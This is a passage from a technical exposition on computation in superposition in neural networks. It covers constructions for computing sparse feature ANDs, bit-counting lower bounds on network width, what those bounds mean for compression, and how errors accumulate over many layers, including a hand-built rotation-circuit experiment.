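$$a_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(C_1D_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(C_0D_0\,a - 1)\big),$$

followed by the thresholding.

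There are two sources of noise. The first is the permutation: D₀ gives small false readings on absent features, and C₀ adds many of them together on each neuron. A bias of exactly −1 doesn't always remove this noise, although the proof treats the ReLU as removing it once it is small. For example, a neuron that gets one active input plus noise of 0.1 has a total of 1.1 before the bias, so it outputs 0.1. If the noise is below 1/4, changing the bias to −5/4 fixes this, because the neuron then outputs 0 when only one input is present and at least 3/4 when both are.

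The second source is chance overlap between the sets. If two active features have no AND in common, but one neuron happens to belong to an output of each, that neuron receives 2 and wrongly outputs 1. Thresholding each neuron can't correct this, since the false 1 is exactly as large as a real one. But the false 1s are scattered, so a single false 1 adds only about 1/log m′ to the average over any set, while a real AND switches on its whole set. Steps 4 and 5 use this difference to remove the false 1s, which is why they are needed even though the outputs already have a code after step 3. The extra round of decompression and compression adds noise, again of order m′log²m′/n² in the simplest case, but this noise consists of many small pieces that stay below the final threshold.

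Only the construction is random. Once the weights are chosen, one can test every pair of active inputs and start again if any answer is wrong, so the finished network is exact on every allowed input.

### Giving each input its own neurons

Hänni and colleagues compute the AND of every pair of features, a task they call the universal AND. With m inputs there are m(m − 1)/2 outputs, so giving each output its own set of neurons would be impractical for large m. Instead, they connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, chosen without regard to which ANDs will be needed.

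The first version of the construction takes the m features uncompressed. The weight from each input to each neuron is 1 with probability ρ = log²m/√n and 0 otherwise. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so its output is positive when at least two of the inputs connected to it are active. To read the AND of features i and j, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both, of which there are about ρ²n = log⁴m.

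For example, take 1,000 features, 20,000 neurons and ρ = 0.05, with three features active. Every pair shares about 50 neurons. The average readings for a pair are then:

| State of the pair | What causes the error | Size of the error | Average reading in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | A third active feature on the same neuron adds 1 | Order k² log²m/√n | 1.05 |
| One active | One other active feature on the same neuron is enough to produce an output | Order k² log²m/√n | 0.10 |
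| Neither active | Two other active features must be on the same neuron | Order k³ log⁴m/n | 0.007 |

The readings vary from pair to pair because each one averages over only about 50 neurons. In the middle case, the standard deviation is about 0.04, so a cutoff at 1/2 gets nearly every case right. There are 499,500 ANDs, or about 25 for each neuron.

The errors depend on the number of features only through its logarithm. To keep every reading within ε of the truth for a fixed k, Hänni and colleagues need on the order of log⁸m/ε² neurons. For large m this is far fewer than one per AND, but log⁸m is still large at any realistic m. With natural logarithms, it is already about 5 million for a thousand features, so the theorem gives a much more pessimistic estimate than the example.

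The same design extends to ANDs of more than two features. For r features, the bias becomes −(r − 1), and the connections must be denser, with ρ about log²m/n^{1/r}, so that any r features still share enough neurons. Any Boolean function of a few inputs is a weighted sum of ANDs, so one layer can make all such functions readable. However, a circuit with L successive layers of gates can need ANDs of up to 2^L inputs, so the number of neurons required grows quickly with the circuit's depth.

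### Why the number of outputs per input matters

Adler and Shavit use both designs and choose between them by counting how many outputs each input affects, which they call its feature influence.

With m′ = 100 million outputs, and ignoring constant factors, the width √m′ ln m′ is about 184,000 neurons, and each output has a set of about 18. An input that feeds 100 outputs occupies about 1,840 neurons. Two such inputs overlap by chance on 1,840²/184,000, or about 18 neurons, so a single AND has about as many false 1s as real ones. The averaging step still works at that level. If each input feeds 1,000 outputs, the overlap is about 100 times larger, at roughly 1,800 neurons, which is too many for the averaging step to recover the signal. The averaging step stops working when an input feeds more than about m′^{1/4} outputs, which is 100 here.

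Each heavily used input therefore gets its own set of neurons, as in the universal AND. The set is a random hundredth of the neurons, again about 1,840, no matter how many outputs the input feeds. Two inputs still share about 18 neurons, which are used to compute their AND.

Noise from decompression prevents us from doing this for every input. Each neuron now adds the readings of a hundredth of all the inputs, and the reading of an absent input averages about 0.0001. If every input feeds more than 100 outputs, there can be at most 2 million inputs, since each output has only two inputs. The noise is then about 2, which a somewhat wider layer can fix. With 100 million inputs that each feed a couple of outputs, the noise would be about 100.

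When an AND combines a heavily used input with a lightly used one, Adler and Shavit give the heavily used input its own set of neurons and place the lightly used input on some of them. Hänni and colleagues use much the same method to compute a chosen list of about m ANDs rather than every possible AND. They treat the features as vertices of a graph and the ANDs as edges, then split the graph into pieces in which vertices on the same side have limited numbers of edges. They place the less connected features inside the neuron sets of the more connected ones.

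Inputs that feed more than √m′ outputs are few enough that each can have its own neurons in the input code. But if two of these inputs are active at once, a constant fraction of the layer produces false 1s. Adler and Shavit add one neuron that detects this case and sends a large negative signal to every output in that part of the network. A separate part, built for pairs of these inputs, computes the AND of the two.

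### When more features are active

The detector neuron works only because at most two features are active at once. If two very heavily used inputs and one light input were active together, it would wrongly turn off the ANDs that include the light input.

To allow k active features, Adler and Shavit build many pairs of copies of the network and assign each input at random to one copy in each pair. In any one pair of copies, the probability that two given active features land in one copy and the other k − 2 land in the other is 1/2^{k−1}. With enough copies, any two features in any set of k active features are alone together in at least one copy. Another detector turns off the copies that contain too many active features, and the network adds up the remaining copies' answers and caps the sum at 1.

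This multiplies the width by a factor of order k2^k log m, which is about 10,000 log m at k = 10. If the constants are 1 and there are about as many inputs as outputs, the compressed network would have fewer neurons than outputs only above roughly 10¹⁴ outputs. The theorem allows k to grow with log m′, but the construction is practical only for two or three active features. Adler and Shavit acknowledge the exponential dependence on k as a limitation.

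In the design of Hänni and colleagues, errors grow as k² or k³, so the width needed for a given error grows as a power of k instead of exponentially. However, the outputs are only approximate. Both designs assume that the features are exactly 0 or 1, and in both, someone who knows the code chooses the weights. Hänni and colleagues add that it is unclear how many features in real networks are sparse at all.

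### Two different widths for compressed inputs

The first version of the universal AND takes m uncompressed inputs. To make it accept compressed ones, Hänni and colleagues multiply the input weights by a decompression map, which again gives an n-by-n matrix. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they give the resulting width as about m^{2/3} neurons in their abstract but about √m in their single-layer theorem.

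A rough calculation supports the first. For two features to share any neurons, each neuron has to take input from at least about m/√n of the features. For each active feature, the reading of an absent one is off by about 1/√n, with a random sign. The noise on the neuron is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt n}}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt n} = \frac{\sqrt m}{n^{3/4}},$$

which drops below 1 when n is larger than m^{2/3}. For a million features, this is 10,000 neurons. With √m = 1,000 neurons, the noise would be about 5.6, more than five times the signal.

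The proof sketch for the √m theorem states that tracking the error terms gives this width but doesn't show the steps. The appendix derives the theorem from the result about a chosen list of ANDs. It takes a network built for about m ANDs of m features, switches off all but √m of the features, and computes the AND of every pair of the remaining features. This leaves √m inputs and on the order of m ANDs, so the smaller width most likely comes from mixing up the two counts. The larger width also agrees with the limit on the paper's error correction layers for deep networks, which need m to be at most about n^{1.5}.

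### Random layers make every AND readable

Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear map can read the AND of every pair of features from a layer with random weights, so neither width is a limit on reading ANDs.

If the weights are independent Gaussians and the biases are zero, a readout for features i and j can add the outputs of the neurons whose weights from i and j have the same sign, subtract the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs, and rescale the result.

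When features i and j are both active, a neuron's weights from them reinforce each other if they have the same sign and partly cancel if they have opposite signs. Reinforcement makes the inputs to the ReLU larger in magnitude, so neurons with same-sign weights have a larger average output than neurons with opposite-sign weights. When only i is active, the sign of the weight from j doesn't affect the neuron's output, so the two groups have the same average output and cancel. They also cancel when neither feature is active.

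When i and j are the only active features and the weights have variance 1, the signed output per neuron averages about 0.23. Rescaling this average to 1 also magnifies the random fluctuations. With 10,000 neurons and two active features, the rescaled fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 0.04. In general, the error falls as 1/√n for fixed k, so the number of neurons again depends on m only through logarithms.

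This also works when the inputs are compressed, for any m up to a fixed power of n. The random layer avoids the noise that led to m^{2/3} because it does not estimate the m features. It multiplies a = Cx by random weights directly, and a is a sum over only the k active features, so absent features contribute nothing. Overlaps between feature directions still cause some error because they make the effective weights of different features slightly dependent. The activation vectors must also have nearly the same length on every input. Hänni and colleagues add two layers to ensure this, and in their discussion they describe these layers as a technical device.

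The more complicated constructions are still needed with random layers, because readable ANDs aren't yet in a form that the next layer can use like the original features. Suppose the next layer needs m′ particular ANDs, written in a particular code. The matrix that writes them must add up many readings on each neuron, as T did for the permutation, so their small errors add up too. If those errors behave like random noise, the required width is again around √m′, up to logarithms. In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe the same separation for certain families of sparse Boolean tasks, where a network of fixed depth that can compute any task in the family has to be wider than a layer that only stores the results.

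Researchers fit linear readouts, called linear probes, to a network's activations to test whether they contain some property. The theorem implies that a probe can detect a combination of features even if the network doesn't use that combination. For example, if one layer contains "French" and "food" as separate features, a random next layer would make their AND readable, so a probe that detects French texts about food doesn't show that the network uses this combination. The same goes for "exactly one of the two", which equals x₁ + x₂ minus twice the AND. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the researcher Sam Marks found in 2024 that probes could detect such combinations of arbitrary concepts in language models.

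They conclude that even a direction that explains 80 percent of a concept's variance may not be strong evidence that the model uses the concept. The theorem doesn't prove that any particular probe succeeds for this reason, since trained weights aren't random and real features needn't be sparse or Boolean. But it suggests a control, which is to replace the layer's weights with random ones and fit the probe again. If the probe does equally well, its success isn't evidence that training put the combination there. For a similar reason, Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence. A claim near the top requires changing the feature inside the network and measuring the effect on the network's behavior.

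## How many features can a network of a given size compute?

The constructions in the previous section need about √m′ log m′ neurons to compute m′ outputs, while storing m′ features needs only a width logarithmic in m′. Adler and Shavit prove that no design can compute with far fewer neurons if one architecture has to handle every function in a large family. The proof relies only on counting bits, so it holds for any activation function and for compressed or uncompressed inputs and outputs.

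### Counting functions

Fix everything about a network except its parameters (the weights and biases), and write the parameters as a string of B bits. The same string always produces the same function, so two different functions need two different strings. There are only $2^B$ strings. An architecture that can realize every function in a family $\mathcal{F}$ therefore needs

$$B \ge \log_2 |\mathcal{F}|,$$

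where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of functions in the family. If the strings can have different lengths, a few functions can have shorter ones, but fewer than one function in 1,000 can save more than 10 bits.

For example, suppose a network must output the ANDs of 10,000 fixed pairs of features, in whatever order someone requests. Specifying one of the 10,000! possible orders takes log₂(10,000!) bits, or about 118,458. A single square layer with n neurons and 8-bit weights has 8n² bits. With 121 neurons, that is 117,128 bits, which is too few even with an 8-bit bias for each neuron. So the layer needs at least 122 neurons.

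As with the permutations in the previous section, the outputs must be in a fixed code. Otherwise the readout, rather than the weights, could hold all the information.

For m′ outputs, log₂(m′!) is roughly m′ log₂(m′/e). If the network has L square layers and b bits per weight, and the biases are ignored, then

$$n \ge \sqrt{\frac{\log_2(m'!)}{L\,b}},$$

which is of order √(m′ log m′) when L and b are constant. Turned around, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n outputs. One 8-bit layer of 1,000 neurons could produce any order of at most about 460,000 outputs, and doubling the width raises this to about 1.66 million.

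The width bound depends on all three assumptions: square layers, constant depth and constant precision. A layer that takes m uncompressed features as input has mn weights, so it can hold the same number of bits with far fewer neurons than a square layer. With 100 square layers, the bit count for the 10,000 ANDs only rules out widths below 13. With unlimited precision, a single weight could hold all 118,458 bits. The bound on the total number of parameter bits doesn't depend on any of these assumptions.

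Dropping the fixed order weakens the bound but doesn't remove it. There are 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features, and specifying 10,000 of them takes about 70,700 bits, so one 8-bit layer would still need about 94 neurons.

### Networks that make mistakes

Trained networks get some inputs wrong, and for some families of functions, the bound no longer holds if errors are allowed. Suppose all the functions in a family agree except on one input. A network that matches them everywhere else and always gives the same answer on that input is wrong on at most one input, whichever function it is meant to compute. It therefore needs no parameters to tell the functions apart.

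Adler and Shavit therefore keep only functions that differ from one another on many inputs. If the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, they choose a subfamily in which any two functions differ on more than a fraction 2ε. This works like an error-correcting code, in which a receiver can repair a garbled message because the valid messages are far apart:

1. A sender picks a function F from the subfamily and sends its parameter string.
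2. The receiver runs the network on every input and gets a list of answers, of which at most a fraction ε are wrong.
3. Any other function in the subfamily differs from F on more than 2ε of the inputs, so it differs from the received list on more than ε.
4. F is therefore the closest match, and the receiver recovers it.

The strings must still distinguish every function in the subfamily, so B is at least log₂ of the subfamily's size.

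For the different orders of m′ outputs, one can build the subfamily greedily by picking an order, discarding every order that differs from it in at most 2εm′ places, and repeating with the orders that are left. Each pick removes at most m′!/((1 − 2ε)m′)! orders, so the subfamily contains at least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! orders. With 10,000 outputs and 10 percent errors, this lower bound is 8,000!. Specifying one of that many orders takes about 92,200 bits, which requires at least 108 neurons. Allowing 25 percent errors lowers the minimum only to 83 neurons.

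But the error rate depends on which inputs are counted. In a case like this one, Adler and Shavit use 10,000 test inputs, each of which switches on the two features of one listed pair, so exactly one output should be 1. If the test instead covered all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features, the correct outputs would be all zeros for 98 percent of the pairs. A network that always outputs zero would then pass with an error rate of 2 percent and would need no parameters.

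### The gap between storing and computing

An activation vector only has to identify what is active on the current input, and picking out one of 10,000 outputs takes about 13 bits. The weights have to determine the right output for every input, which takes 118,458 bits for the same 10,000 outputs.

The table compares the width sufficient for storage with the width necessary for computation. The storage column uses the random code from the section on reading errors, with at most two active features and every reading off by less than 1/2. The computation column gives the minimum width for one 8-bit layer that can produce its outputs in any order.

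| Number of features | Enough to store them | Necessary to compute them |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 590 | 122 |
| 1 million | about 880 | 1,521 |
| 1 billion | about 1,330 | about 59,600 |

With 10,000 features, the lower bound for computing is smaller than the width this code uses for storage, so comparing them doesn't show that computation is harder. The lower bound overtakes the storage width at around 300,000 features. After that the gap grows quickly, and for a fixed number of active features it is exponential.

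The known constructions come close to the lower bound only if one ignores constant and logarithmic factors. For a permutation of a million features, the width estimated in the previous section is about 39,000 neurons, 26 times the minimum in the table. That layer has 1.5 billion weights, although the permutation takes only 18.5 million bits to specify.

The precision of the weights doesn't explain the difference. Adler and Shavit argue that their weights can average a constant number of bits each, because most are small counts times a common factor. That requires a variable-length code, which the network has to decode before using the weights. Ordinary number formats need on the order of log log m′ bits per weight.

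A network could also memorize the answer for each input. With m features and two active at a time, there are about m²/2 inputs, so memorizing the answers takes on the order of m² bits, up to logarithms. When m′ is close to m, the AND construction needs far fewer bits because it uses the structure of the task instead of treating each answer as arbitrary.

### Why the universal AND can be narrower

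The universal AND construction from Hänni and colleagues seems to violate the lower bound. A million features have about 500 billion pairs, and the construction computes the AND of each pair. With compressed inputs, it would need a width of m^{2/3} for m features, which is 10,000 neurons here, ignoring logarithms. But under the lower bound, one 8-bit layer that could produce 500 billion outputs in any order would need at least 1.5 million neurons.

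There is no contradiction, because the universal AND is a single function, and specifying the only member of a family takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The weights can be drawn at random once and never need to change for a different list of ANDs, because the network already computes every AND.

The readouts select the outputs. Each AND has its own readout vector, and Hänni and colleagues don't count these vectors towards the width. Rearranging the readouts changes the order of the ANDs without changing the neurons. If the next layer instead needs 10,000 particular ANDs in a fixed code, the weights have to specify which ANDs to compute and where each one goes in the code.

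Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take this separation further in *The Ball and the Box*. They store the features in a random Gaussian code and give every AND its own threshold unit, which adds the readings of its two features and compares the sum with a cutoff. Without interference, the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious cutoff is 3/2. They measure the network's size only by the width of the stored vector.

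For a million features with ten active, the leading-order formula gives about 2,190 dimensions for every AND to be correct with high probability. Raising the cutoff to about 1.63 reduces this to about 1,370, because far more ANDs should be off than on. Both numbers are rough, since the formulas are exact only in the limit of large k and m/k. They are still tiny compared with the 500 billion outputs, but they don't include the 500 billion threshold units.

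Requiring the average number of wrong outputs to approach zero is stricter, and takes about 2,580 dimensions with the cutoff at 3/2 or 1,520 with the best cutoff. A feature with an unusually high reading can cause errors in many ANDs at once, so a few very bad inputs can keep the average large even when nearly every input has no errors.

The published bounds differ in what they count as well as in their error criteria:

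| Task | Active features | Error criterion | Width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store m features, read by one linear map (Garg and colleagues) | k | Within ε on every input | k² log m is enough |
| All pairwise ANDs of m features, one uncounted unit per AND (Li and colleagues) | k, chosen at random | All correct with high probability | k log m is enough and necessary for this kind of code and readout |
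| All pairwise ANDs, uncompressed inputs (Hänni and colleagues) | Fixed k | Within ε on every input | log⁸m/ε² is enough |
| All pairwise ANDs, compressed inputs (Hänni and colleagues) | Fixed k | Within ε on every input | m^{2/3} in the abstract, √m in the theorem, ignoring logarithms |
| Any sparse circuit with m gates per layer (Hänni and colleagues) | At most k in every layer | Within ε on all but a negligible fraction of inputs | m^{2/3}k² is enough, ignoring logarithms |
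| Any ordered list of m′ ANDs (Adler and Shavit) | At most 2 | Exact | √m′ log m′ is enough |
| The same task, lower bound (Adler and Shavit) | 2 | Correct on more than half of m′ chosen inputs | √(m′ log m′) is necessary at constant depth and precision |

The lower bound applies to the circuit result because that result covers a whole family of functions, and a width of m^{2/3} satisfies the bound. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* attributes the higher capacity of Adler and Shavit's design to its thresholding. But Shi and colleagues point out that exactness alone can't explain the differences in the table, since a cutoff also makes the approximate readings exact when ε is below 1/2.

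All of the upper bounds assume sparse inputs. Adler and Shavit credit Ryan Williams with showing why this assumption is hard to drop. A single layer that computed m′ ANDs on inputs that need not be sparse, using substantially fewer than m′/log m′ neurons, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard conjecture about how long it takes to find two perpendicular vectors in a list.

### Does this limit model compression?

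Adler and Shavit claim that their bound sets a fundamental limit on three ways to shrink a model. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, pruning sets many weights to zero, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one.

The claim holds for a method that must work on every member of a large family. In the example with 10,000 ANDs, going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights raises the minimum width from 122 to 173. Pruning 90 percent of the 8-bit weights raises it to 306, even counting the information carried by the choice of which weights to keep. A distilled network with one 8-bit layer needs at least 122 neurons, no matter how good its teacher is.

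A trained model, though, is one function, and some functions have very short descriptions. For example, the ordering that leaves every output in place can be specified in one sentence. Adler and Shavit accept that a single trained language model falls outside their framework, but reply that their bound concerns what the architecture could express before training. That is a reasonable point about architectures, but it doesn't tell an engineer how far a particular model can shrink.

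They also sketch a way to extend the bound to language models, which is to shuffle the r words of a training corpus in many different ways and train the same architecture on each version. If any two sufficiently different shuffles led to functions that differ on enough inputs, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits. They don't prove this premise, and it can't hold for a corpus that is large compared with the model. Specifying the order of a trillion words can take about 38 trillion bits, but a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights has only 1.6 trillion bits, so many very different shuffles would have to produce exactly the same model.

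Shi and colleagues say that anyone applying the bound to distillation or pruning must first show that the model's task and parameter count meet the bound's assumptions. For a real model, that means finding a large set of alternatives that the compressed model might have to preserve, such as arbitrary facts that nothing else in the model predicts. These alternatives must also differ on enough of the inputs used to evaluate the compressed model. Losing many rare facts may barely change the average score on ordinary text, much as the all-zero network was right 98 percent of the time. The parameter count must include every bit that depends on the task, including any readouts or lookup tables outside the main weights.

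Even then, the bound could be too low to matter. Adler and Shavit cite the roughly twelve million interpretable features that Anthropic researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. If the model had to compute that many ANDs in an arbitrary order, the bound would be about 265 million bits, or 33 megabytes, which is tiny for a language model. The Anthropic researchers thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model has. With a thousand times as many features, the bound would be 48 gigabytes, the size of 24 billion 16-bit weights.

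## What happens to the error over many layers?

In a deep network, each layer's input includes errors from the previous layer. Adler and Shavit threshold after every stage, which resets the error to exactly zero. A network that passes approximate values forward needs another way to keep small errors from growing.

### How noise enters the next layer

Suppose a layer stores m features in n dimensions with a tight-frame code, so that R has ones on its diagonal, and the next layer has to apply a permutation P. Let e be the list of reading errors in the current layer, so the readings are x + e. The compressed weight matrix CPD turns the activations into CP(x + e), and the errors in the next layer's readings are

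$$RP(x+e) - Px = (R-I)Px + RPe.$$

The first term is new interference from the k active features, typically about √(k/n) in size. The second is the old error after another pass through R. Each row of R has squared length m/n, so if the old errors look like unrelated noise, this pass multiplies their typical size by √(m/n). That factor is above 1 whenever there are more features than dimensions.

In the earlier example with 10,000 features, 1,000 dimensions and 10 active features, the typical reading error was 0.095. Each permutation increases the error by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The error is about 0.32 after one permutation and about 1 after two, which is as large as the signal.

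A nonlinearity can stop this growth by blocking noise. If noise gets through on only a fraction f of the neurons, the growth factor falls to g = √(fm/n), and the typical error ε changes from one layer to the next as

$$\varepsilon_{l+1}^2 \approx g^2\,\varepsilon_l^2 + \frac{k}{n}.$$

If g is below 1, the error levels off at √(k/n)/√(1 − g²). If g is 1, the squared error rises by the same amount at each layer, so the error grows as the square root of the depth. If g is above 1, the error grows exponentially. The error therefore levels off only if f is below n/m, so a network with ten times as many features as dimensions has to block noise on more than nine tenths of its neurons for the error to level off.

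However, f depends on the noise. A ReLU with a negative bias blocks noise only up to the size of the bias. Larger noise gets through on more neurons and makes the noise in the next layer larger, so the same network can be stable when the noise starts small but break down when it starts slightly larger.

### A layer that only removes errors

Hänni and colleagues design an error correction layer, which takes approximate readings of 0-or-1 features and writes the same features back with less interference:

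1. A new code gives each feature a random set of about √(n/k) neurons, with a random sign on each.
2. The layer estimates every feature from the old activations and adds the signed estimate to that feature's neurons. This is all linear, so one n-by-n matrix can do it.
3. Each neuron's value goes through a staircase function, which rounds anything within 1/3 of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 to that whole number.

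One step of the staircase is 3 ReLU(z − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(z − 2/3), which is 0 for z up to 1/3 and 1 for z above 2/3. The full staircase has four steps, so it takes eight ReLUs for each of the n values.

If the old errors shift every value by less than 1/3, rounding removes them completely, and the only remaining error comes from the new code. The active features share about one neuron in total with any given feature, so a typical reading is off by about √(k/n). The guaranteed bound on the error is larger by a logarithmic factor.

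The layer works only if the incoming errors are small enough. Each neuron adds up estimates of about m/√(nk) features, and the random signs make their errors partly cancel. An incoming error of size ε therefore shifts a neuron's value by about

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt m}{(nk)^{1/4}},$$

which has to stay well below 1/3. The theorem states a slightly stricter condition, that ε is below about n^{1/4}/(√m k^{1/4}). For a fixed k, the layer can accept errors as small as the ones it produces only if m is at most about n^{1.5}. This is why the width m^{2/3} appears in the results for deep networks.

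The constants are large enough to matter. With a million dimensions and four active features, each feature gets 500 neurons and the typical output error is 0.002. Suppose the noise on each neuron has to be five times smaller than 1/3, so that rounding almost never goes wrong. The layer can then handle about 2.2 million features, only about twice the number of dimensions. Its staircases need 8 million ReLUs, whereas cleaning up each feature separately with two ReLUs would take only 4.4 million. On the same estimate, the correction layer needs fewer ReLUs than separate cleanup only above roughly 3 million dimensions.

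### Deep circuits

Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with error correction layers to prove a theorem about deep logic circuits. Each circuit has L layers of m gates, with at most two inputs per gate and at most k active outputs in any layer. AND layers are enough to compute the gates, since any gate with at most two inputs is a weighted sum of ANDs.

The theorem gives a network with 2L layers and a width of about m^{2/3}k², ignoring logarithms, for any depth L up to a fixed power of m. An AND layer leaves an error of order k/√n, because k active features produce on the order of k² active ANDs. The correction layer then reduces this error to about √(k/n), so the error doesn't grow with depth. Putting k/√n into the stated tolerance gives a width of about m^{2/3}k^{5/3}, so the theorem's k² factor is larger than the correction layer requires.

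The guarantee covers all inputs on which the circuit stays sparse, except for a fraction that falls faster than any fixed power of 1/m. If k is fixed, the number of possible inputs grows only as a power of m, so a suitable choice of random weights works on all of them.

The proof of the deep theorem is a three-sentence sketch. It relies on the theorem for ANDs of compressed inputs, whose width of √m is probably a mistake, and it doesn't trace the errors through an AND layer and then a correction layer. The argument for the correction layer is much more detailed. The appendix contains unfinished notes, including a reminder to check a bound, but these concern random layers, which the deep theorem doesn't use.

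### Many small networks inside a large one

Logic gates can be replaced with small neural networks, often called circuits, that do arbitrary things. Suppose there are T circuits, and at most k of them receive a nonzero input at once. The aim is to run all T inside one larger network that has too few neurons to give each circuit its own.

In the first published version of this construction, every network has a residual stream. Each small network has d stream dimensions and w neurons per layer, and the large network has n stream dimensions and N neurons per layer. Each small network gets a random d-dimensional part of the large stream. Each of its neurons gets about log N copies among the large network's neurons, and averaging the copies recovers the neuron's value.

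An active circuit leaks a signal of about √(d/n) into any other circuit's part of the stream. Each large neuron takes input from about (Tw log N)/N circuits, so with k active circuits the noise on the neuron is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,T\,w\,d\,\log N}{N\,n}}.$$

One layer of a circuit has roughly wd parameters, and one layer of the large network has roughly Nn, so the noise stays small when the large network has somewhat more than k times as many parameters as all the circuits together. Capacity therefore depends on the number of parameters rather than the number of neurons. If w and d are 10, N and n are 10,000 and k is 10, the estimate allows about 100,000 circuits, ignoring logarithms and constants. Only 1,000 would fit if each had its own neurons.

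By the counting argument in the previous section, the number of arbitrary circuits can't grow much faster than this.

The noise estimate is right for one layer but wrong for several. The original calculation included an error left over from the previous layer but estimated only the new interference from active circuits. The leftover error is spread over the whole stream, so all T circuits, including the inactive ones, read it and write it back. With nothing to block it, this noise grows by a factor of about √(Td/n) per layer, as in the permutation case but with Td in place of m.

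### The corrected construction

A revised version from June 2025 keeps the conclusion about parameters but changes how the circuits share neurons. It drops the residual stream, so the large network is a plain stack of layers with n neurons each, and each circuit has d neurons per layer. It divides each large layer into d groups, one for each neuron position in a circuit. Each circuit neuron gets S of the neurons in its group, chosen so that any two circuits share at most one neuron per group. The assignment changes at every layer so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

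The construction assumes that few circuits are active at once, that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, and that an inactive circuit's neurons are all zero. Those neurons must also stay at zero when they receive a little noise.

There are three possible errors:

- Overlap error comes from active circuits that share neurons with other circuits. Two circuits share a neuron in a given group with probability of about S²d/n, and a shared neuron passes on 1/S of the signal. The mean squared leak is therefore about d/n, whatever S is.
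- Propagation error comes from inactive circuits that pick up overlap error in one layer and pass it to active circuits in the next. Each inactive circuit contributes little, but there are nearly T of them.
- Switching error comes from noise that turns a ReLU on or off. It adds nothing significant beyond the other two as long as the noise is small.

| Layer | Typical error in an active circuit | Typical error in an inactive circuit |
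|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | √((k − 1)d/n) | √(kd/n) |
| l, from 2 onwards | √((l − 1)kTd²/n²) | √(kd/n) |

The error in the inactive circuits stays the same from layer to layer because most neurons block the noise. Only neurons that belong to an active circuit are open, and they are at most about kSd/n of the layer. The active circuits need open neurons to compute, so noise passes through and accumulates over the layers. Their error grows as the square root of the depth, as it does when g is 1.

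The average error stays small if kTd²/n² is small. Requiring every circuit to work on every allowed input is stricter and limits T to about n²/(k²d²), ignoring logarithms. The redundancy S doesn't affect the average overlap error, but it limits the worst case to about k/S.

Propagation error first appears in layer 2, because the designer can place the first layer's inputs where they don't cause any. A toy model with only one computing layer therefore lacks the main source of noise. Adding noise to its inputs would make the test more realistic.

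### Testing the construction with rotations

In December 2025, the designers tested the corrected construction by writing a network's weights by hand. Each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector five times in a row, by an angle chosen randomly for that circuit, but only if a switch was on.

A plain rotation wouldn't work, because it rotates small noise just as it rotates a signal and never sets it to zero. The circuits therefore calculate

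$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(Qx + 2\alpha - 1) - \alpha,$$

where Q is the rotation matrix and α is the switch. If α is 1 and x has length at most 1, the ReLU changes nothing and the result is Qx. If α is 0, the ReLU outputs zero, even if x contains some noise.

The switch also has to survive from layer to layer. A single neuron computing ReLU(2α − 1) would preserve 0 and 1, but it would double any small error in an active switch at each layer. The circuits use two neurons instead:

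$$\alpha' = \mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - \tfrac12) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - \tfrac32).$$

This function is 0 for α up to 1/4 and 1 for α above 3/4, so it removes errors of up to 1/4. Each circuit has a width of 4, with two neurons for the vector and two for the switch.

The circuits all handle the switch in the same way, so their weights were strongly correlated, which violated one of the construction's assumptions. The designers therefore separated the average weights from the differences between circuits and embedded the two parts differently. They also required that all circuits have the same biases and that active circuits don't amplify errors relative to the signal.

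In the main test, the large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 circuits, with six of its neurons assigned to each circuit neuron. The circuits had 2,228 neurons per layer in total, so the compression was only a little more than twofold. At this width and redundancy, the method of assigning neurons couldn't fit more than 557 circuits, and counting pairs of neurons shows that no method could fit more than 2,075.

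A circuit that always output zero would have a mean squared error of 1. With one active circuit, the average error was below this for the first four rotations, and with two or three active circuits it was below it for the first three. The worst cases were much less encouraging:

| Active circuits | Rotations for which every tested circuit had an error below 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | The first two |
| 2 | The first one |
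| 3 | None |

The theoretical predictions were accurate while the errors were small. For one active circuit, the designers' formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 after five rotations, but the measured error had reached at least 1 by then. The formula assumes that noise never turns on neurons that only inactive circuits use. In the test, noise did turn them on, which let through more noise and turned on still more neurons. The designers call this a "seizure".

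The breakdown began with the switches of inactive circuits, and a rough estimate shows why. Each large neuron serves about 13 circuits and adds up the noise from all of them. When one circuit is active, about 13 percent of the inactive switches have the value 1/6 instead of 0. The total noise on a neuron then varies by about 0.2, which is close to the cutoff of 0.25.

In the tests, the framework held when T(d/n)² was below about 0.004. The main test was above this limit, at about 0.009. For circuits of width 4 in a network of width 1,000, the limit allows about 250 circuits, which is no more than the network could fit without superposition by giving each circuit its own neurons.

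Wider networks should do better, because the limit on the number of circuits grows as n², while the number of circuits with their own neurons grows only as n. If the cutoff of 0.004 still held at a width of 10,000, the network could run 25,000 circuits instead of 2,500. This is an extrapolation, because the designers ran their tests on a laptop and acknowledge that networks of that size left little room for superposition.

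Copying the switches unchanged from the input would have kept them free of error, but the goal was to test a method that would also work when later switches depend on earlier computations. Error correction layers could also remove error from the switches, but not from the rotating vectors, which can take any direction, unless the directions were limited to a fixed set. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) gives a construction with no error when exactly one circuit is active, but it doesn't directly extend to several active circuits.

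If independent computations with several steps are this hard to fit, it is unclear how language models memorize so many facts. One possibility is that looking up a fact takes only a step or two, so errors have little chance to build up. Another is that the lookups aren't independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so the same neurons could serve both. Nobody has yet shown that either explanation is right.

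### Do language models correct errors?
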